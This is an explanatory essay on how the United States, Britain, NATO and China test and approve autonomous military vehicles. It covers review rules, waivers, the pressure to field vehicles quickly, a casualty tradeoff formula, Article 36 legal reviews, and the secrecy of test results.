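Cyber testing has had its own manual since February 2026 (date from the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*).

The newer guidebook, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), states that it "is not a directive". It recommends assurance cases, adversarial testing and run-time assurance, so the method for combining the evidence is advisory, while many of the individual tests are compulsory. According to the guidebook, requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad, too narrow or untestable, and components whose workings nobody can inspect will perform in unknown ways in untested scenarios. It also says that removing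 the operator shifts responsibility for safety to designers, developers and testers.

### Updates and waivers

An approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets differ substantially from those the officials approved. So does a variant that faces substantially different enemy countermeasures. This last condition is sensible because test evidence can go out of date even if the software hasn't changed. For example, if an opponent starts using striped tarpaulins, a test against plain ones no longer provides much evidence.

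The directive doesn't define "substantially", which matters most for models that developers retrain every few days. Each version may differ only slightly from the last, but the fiftieth may have little in common with the one officials approved. A programme could deal with this by comparing each new version with the approved one on the same tests, and deciding in advance how large a difference requires another review.

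Changes too small for a new review still need testing to show that they haven't degraded critical safety features. The directive calls for automated tests where feasible. It also requires proof that a system can be reprogrammed quickly, so that developers can correct a fault soon after users discover it. Fast repair is part of robustness, but testing every change delays repairs, and the directive doesn't specify which should take priority.

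In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review. The waiver clause cites only the provisions on senior review, not the section on testing. On paper, even an urgently needed weapon must therefore undergo rigorous and realistic tests, but no senior official has to confirm that it did. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, Congress has since required the department to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any such waiver, and to give the reason, the weapon concerned and the expected duration.

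All this comes from the 2023 directive. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. Anyone relying on a particular clause should check that it is still in force.

The memorandum also requires AI for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in a variety of circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. In one respect that is stricter than our assurance case, which doesn't cover snow. But the definition sets no required level of performance and, unlike the directive's wording, doesn't mention an adaptive opponent. A drone that kept working in unexpected dust could meet it and still fail against a computed patch. Much will depend on the standard test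 methods the memorandum ordered within 120 days, which officials may publish "where appropriate".

### Britain, NATO and China

The British defence ministry's main rule is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, published in November 2024. It is mandatory within the ministry and covers all AI, so our drone would have to comply even if it were unarmed. It also makes senior officers in each part of the ministry responsible for AI. The American approach concentrates its highest level of approval on autonomous weapons. The broader British scope seems better suited to a reconnaissance drone, whose mistakes may do harm only later, when somebody acts on its photograph. However, the American directive is more explicit about opponents who adapt.

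NATO sets principles for military AI, but each member decides for itself whether a vehicle is ready to deploy. Members agreed in 2021 that military AI should be reliable and governable, among other qualities, and NATO's revised AI strategy of 2024 calls for an alliance-wide network for testing and evaluation. Shared test methods would be valuable because one country can learn little from another's test results without knowing which attacks the testers tried. In a report on how NATO will fight with AI, the Atlantic Council argues that military AI creates no new kind of vulnerability but leaves more room for human error and miscalculation. That is true of decoys and jamming, which are much older than machine learning, but harder to accept for backdoors and computed patches.

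Chinese defence researchers describe many of the same problems. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found concerns about poor military data, vulnerable networks, inadequate testing standards and whether commanders could trust AI at all. The articles don't show what tests the Chinese military runs before it fields a vehicle, and researchers anywhere have a reason to stress problems they want funding to solve.

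### The pressure to move faster

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. His memo called some of the office's work redundant and estimated the savings at more than $300 million a year. Under the rules, the office approves exceptions to Manual 5000.101, judges whether tests of major weapons were realistic enough and directs what retesting follows a change. Daily retraining creates more of this work, which the office must now do with about half the staff.

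NSPM-11 calls for rapid deployment and the removal of "unnecessary barriers", although its section on assurance also requires rigorous testing. A memo that Hegseth signed in September 2026, which applies only to counter-drone systems, shows in detail what removing barriers can mean. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use, and that approvers will issue interim or time-limited permissions if tests indicate a low or manageable risk. Approvers must also use another service's results for the same threat to speed up approval. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department reissued the memo in corrected form in November.

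Some of these ideas would suit our drone. An interim permission with conditions is very close to an assurance case with restrictions, and repeating another team's sound test wastes time. But borrowing results is risky because "the same threat" may appear in a different landscape, and a detector that one service tested in a desert may fail in a snowy forest.

On 30 September Hegseth also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would supply drones and robots to all the armed services under a four-star officer (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*). A planning team called Project Agincourt is to have the command working by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the team's memo of 30 November sets deadlines for nominating a commander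 and asking Congress for powers.

It is still undecided who would test the command's vehicles. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a Senate bill that would give a similar command its own budget and operational test authority, though the House of Representatives may not accept the provision. The organisation that wants a vehicle in service could then end up judging whether it is ready. The armed services already have their own test agencies, but this arrangement would make an independent check more important at a time when the office that provides one has shrunk.

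In a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, Project Agincourt's leaders write that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will determine which systems the military buys in quantity. These are good tests of whether a drone is useful, but whether they also test robustness depends on the opponent. If nobody tries to deceive the drones, a competition will favour the fastest and cheapest, and a drone whose detector misses targets under a tarpaulin could win.

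### Waiting or learning in combat

The argument for speed is serious. Soldiers who lack a reconnaissance drone have to scout on foot, and some of them die. Combat also exposes a vehicle to real weather and a real enemy, which no test range can fully reproduce. CSIS argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is learning from every engagement while the United States deliberates. CSIS is inconsistent about Russia's progress, writing in one place that Russia already fields fully autonomous systems and in another that nobody has fielded true autonomy on board a drone. But the argument doesn't depend on this, since an army can also learn from partial autonomy. CSIS still wants testing, and recommends experiments in American exercises with systematic analysis after each mission.

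Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth in a letter about accelerated fielding and compressed testing. Most of the letter concerns harm to American troops, allies and civilians, but Gallego also raises a possibility that most test plans overlook. An opponent might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians or friendly soldiers so that the host country expels American forces. Such an opponent wants the mission to succeed against the wrong target, so a test that counts only completed missions could miss the attack. Gallego cites no case in which this has happened.

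The disagreement is partly about numbers. Suppose a test takes m months, and each month without the drone costs D casualties. The drone has a serious hidden flaw with probability q, the test would find it with probability t, and an undetected flaw would eventually cost F casualties. Waiting for the test saves lives if

$$q\,t\,F > m\,D$$

If troops scouting on foot suffer two casualties a month, they will suffer six while waiting for a three-month test of the drone that would replace them. With a 30 percent chance of a flaw and a test that finds half of all flaws, waiting reduces expected casualties only if the flaw would cause more than 40. A small unarmed drone is unlikely to cause that many, so its owner should probably field it early, with restrictions. For a large fleet of armed drones that an opponent could turn against the troops they support, 40 casualties is not an extreme estimate.

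The formula also shows why the quality of a test matters as much as its length. If the red team is too weak to find the flaw, t is small and the delay has no benefit. Restrictions, such as sending ten drones instead of a thousand or keeping them away from towns, reduce F by limiting the harm an undetected flaw can do while the users learn.

Learning from combat also has limits. A drone that has lost its link and doesn't return leaves no record of what went wrong. The opponent may also discover that a pattern on the roof defeats the drone and save it for a major attack, so months of good results would not reveal the weakness. Anyone who fields a vehicle early therefore needs to keep a red team working on it and to recover or record as many failed missions as possible.

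### Weapon reviews and strategic stability

International law requires a legal review before deployment. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain, China and Russia have joined the protocol. The United States has not, but its Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of autonomous weapons and of modifications to them.

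A lawyer can't review a weapon well without test results. The law forbids attacks with a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, so the reviewer needs to know how often the weapon confuses a civilian van with an armoured vehicle. Its error rate on clean images isn't enough if a cheap pattern makes such mistakes common. Retraining is also a problem, because no legal office could review a new version every day. Lawyers could instead approve a range of changes in advance and restart the review if error rates exceed set limits. Hegseth's counter-drone memo gives reviewers ten days from when they receive the information they need. That deadline applies only to the lawyers, so it does little harm if the tests are good but can't help if they are missing.

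Article 36 requires a state to carry out the review but doesn't require the state to publish it, and only a limited number of states are known to have a regular procedure. The text on autonomous weapons that states agreed in Geneva in September 2026 isn't binding, so it adds no enforceable duty. It can still influence ministries' own rules, which are the source of most of the obligations described above.

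A vehicle that passes its legal review may still cause a crisis if somebody interferes with it. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British foreign ministry published on 29 September, examines how attacks on military AI could affect credibility, escalation, trust and attribution. It concludes that attacks that disrupt or manipulate these systems could undermine strategic stability, the conditions that keep rivals from starting or escalating a war. It also finds that proposals for governing military AI rarely address this risk, because most research focuses on what happens when the systems work.

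For example, suppose false signals shift our drone's estimated position by a few kilometres and it crosses a border. The neighbouring country sees a military drone over its territory, but the owner's log contains the false positions and so shows a normal flight. The owner may sincerely deny the intrusion, and the neighbour has good reason not to believe the denial. A third party that wanted the two countries to fight could have sent the signals. An independent record of the true position, which testers need anyway, would help both governments establish what happened. This example is hypothetical, and there is no public count of such incidents from which to estimate how likely one is.

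### Why the results stay secret

States have a good reason to hide test results. An opponent who learns that a detector misses every truck under a striped tarpaulin can cover its trucks with striped tarpaulins. Even a list of the attacks that a red team tried would help the opponent concentrate on attacks that were not tested.

In practice the secrecy covers much more than weaknesses. In March 2019 the Pentagon stated that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review under Directive 3000.09. Breaking Defense (2023) points out that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the criteria or that those that did had received waivers. By 2023 officials disclosed even less. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes one who confirmed that the process had started but said he couldn't discuss it because it was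 "not unclassified". Outsiders therefore can't tell how many weapons, if any, have undergone the most demanding robustness review in the American system, or whether any have been rejected. Waivers must be reported to Congress, but not necessarily to the public.

Secrecy also harms the military. Suppliers can advertise a single successful demonstration, and nobody who has seen worse results is free to contradict them. Allies who buy the vehicle may have to repeat the tests or take the seller's word. Researchers can't find out whether attacks that work in the laboratory also work in the field, the question behind DARPA's SABER programme, so they may spend years on defences against attacks that work only in the laboratory. If the restrictions on our drone are in a classified report, the soldiers who launch it may never learn that it shouldn't fly over snow.

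A state could publish a good deal about its tests without helping its opponent. The number of flights, the red team's level of access, the pass marks, and the number of vehicles that failed or received waivers reveal no specific weakness, especially if the figures cover several programmes together. The state could still keep the pattern on the tarpaulin secret. Outsiders would have to trust that the testers tried hard enough, but they could at least see whether a claim of robustness is based on twenty flights without a red team or three hundred with one.
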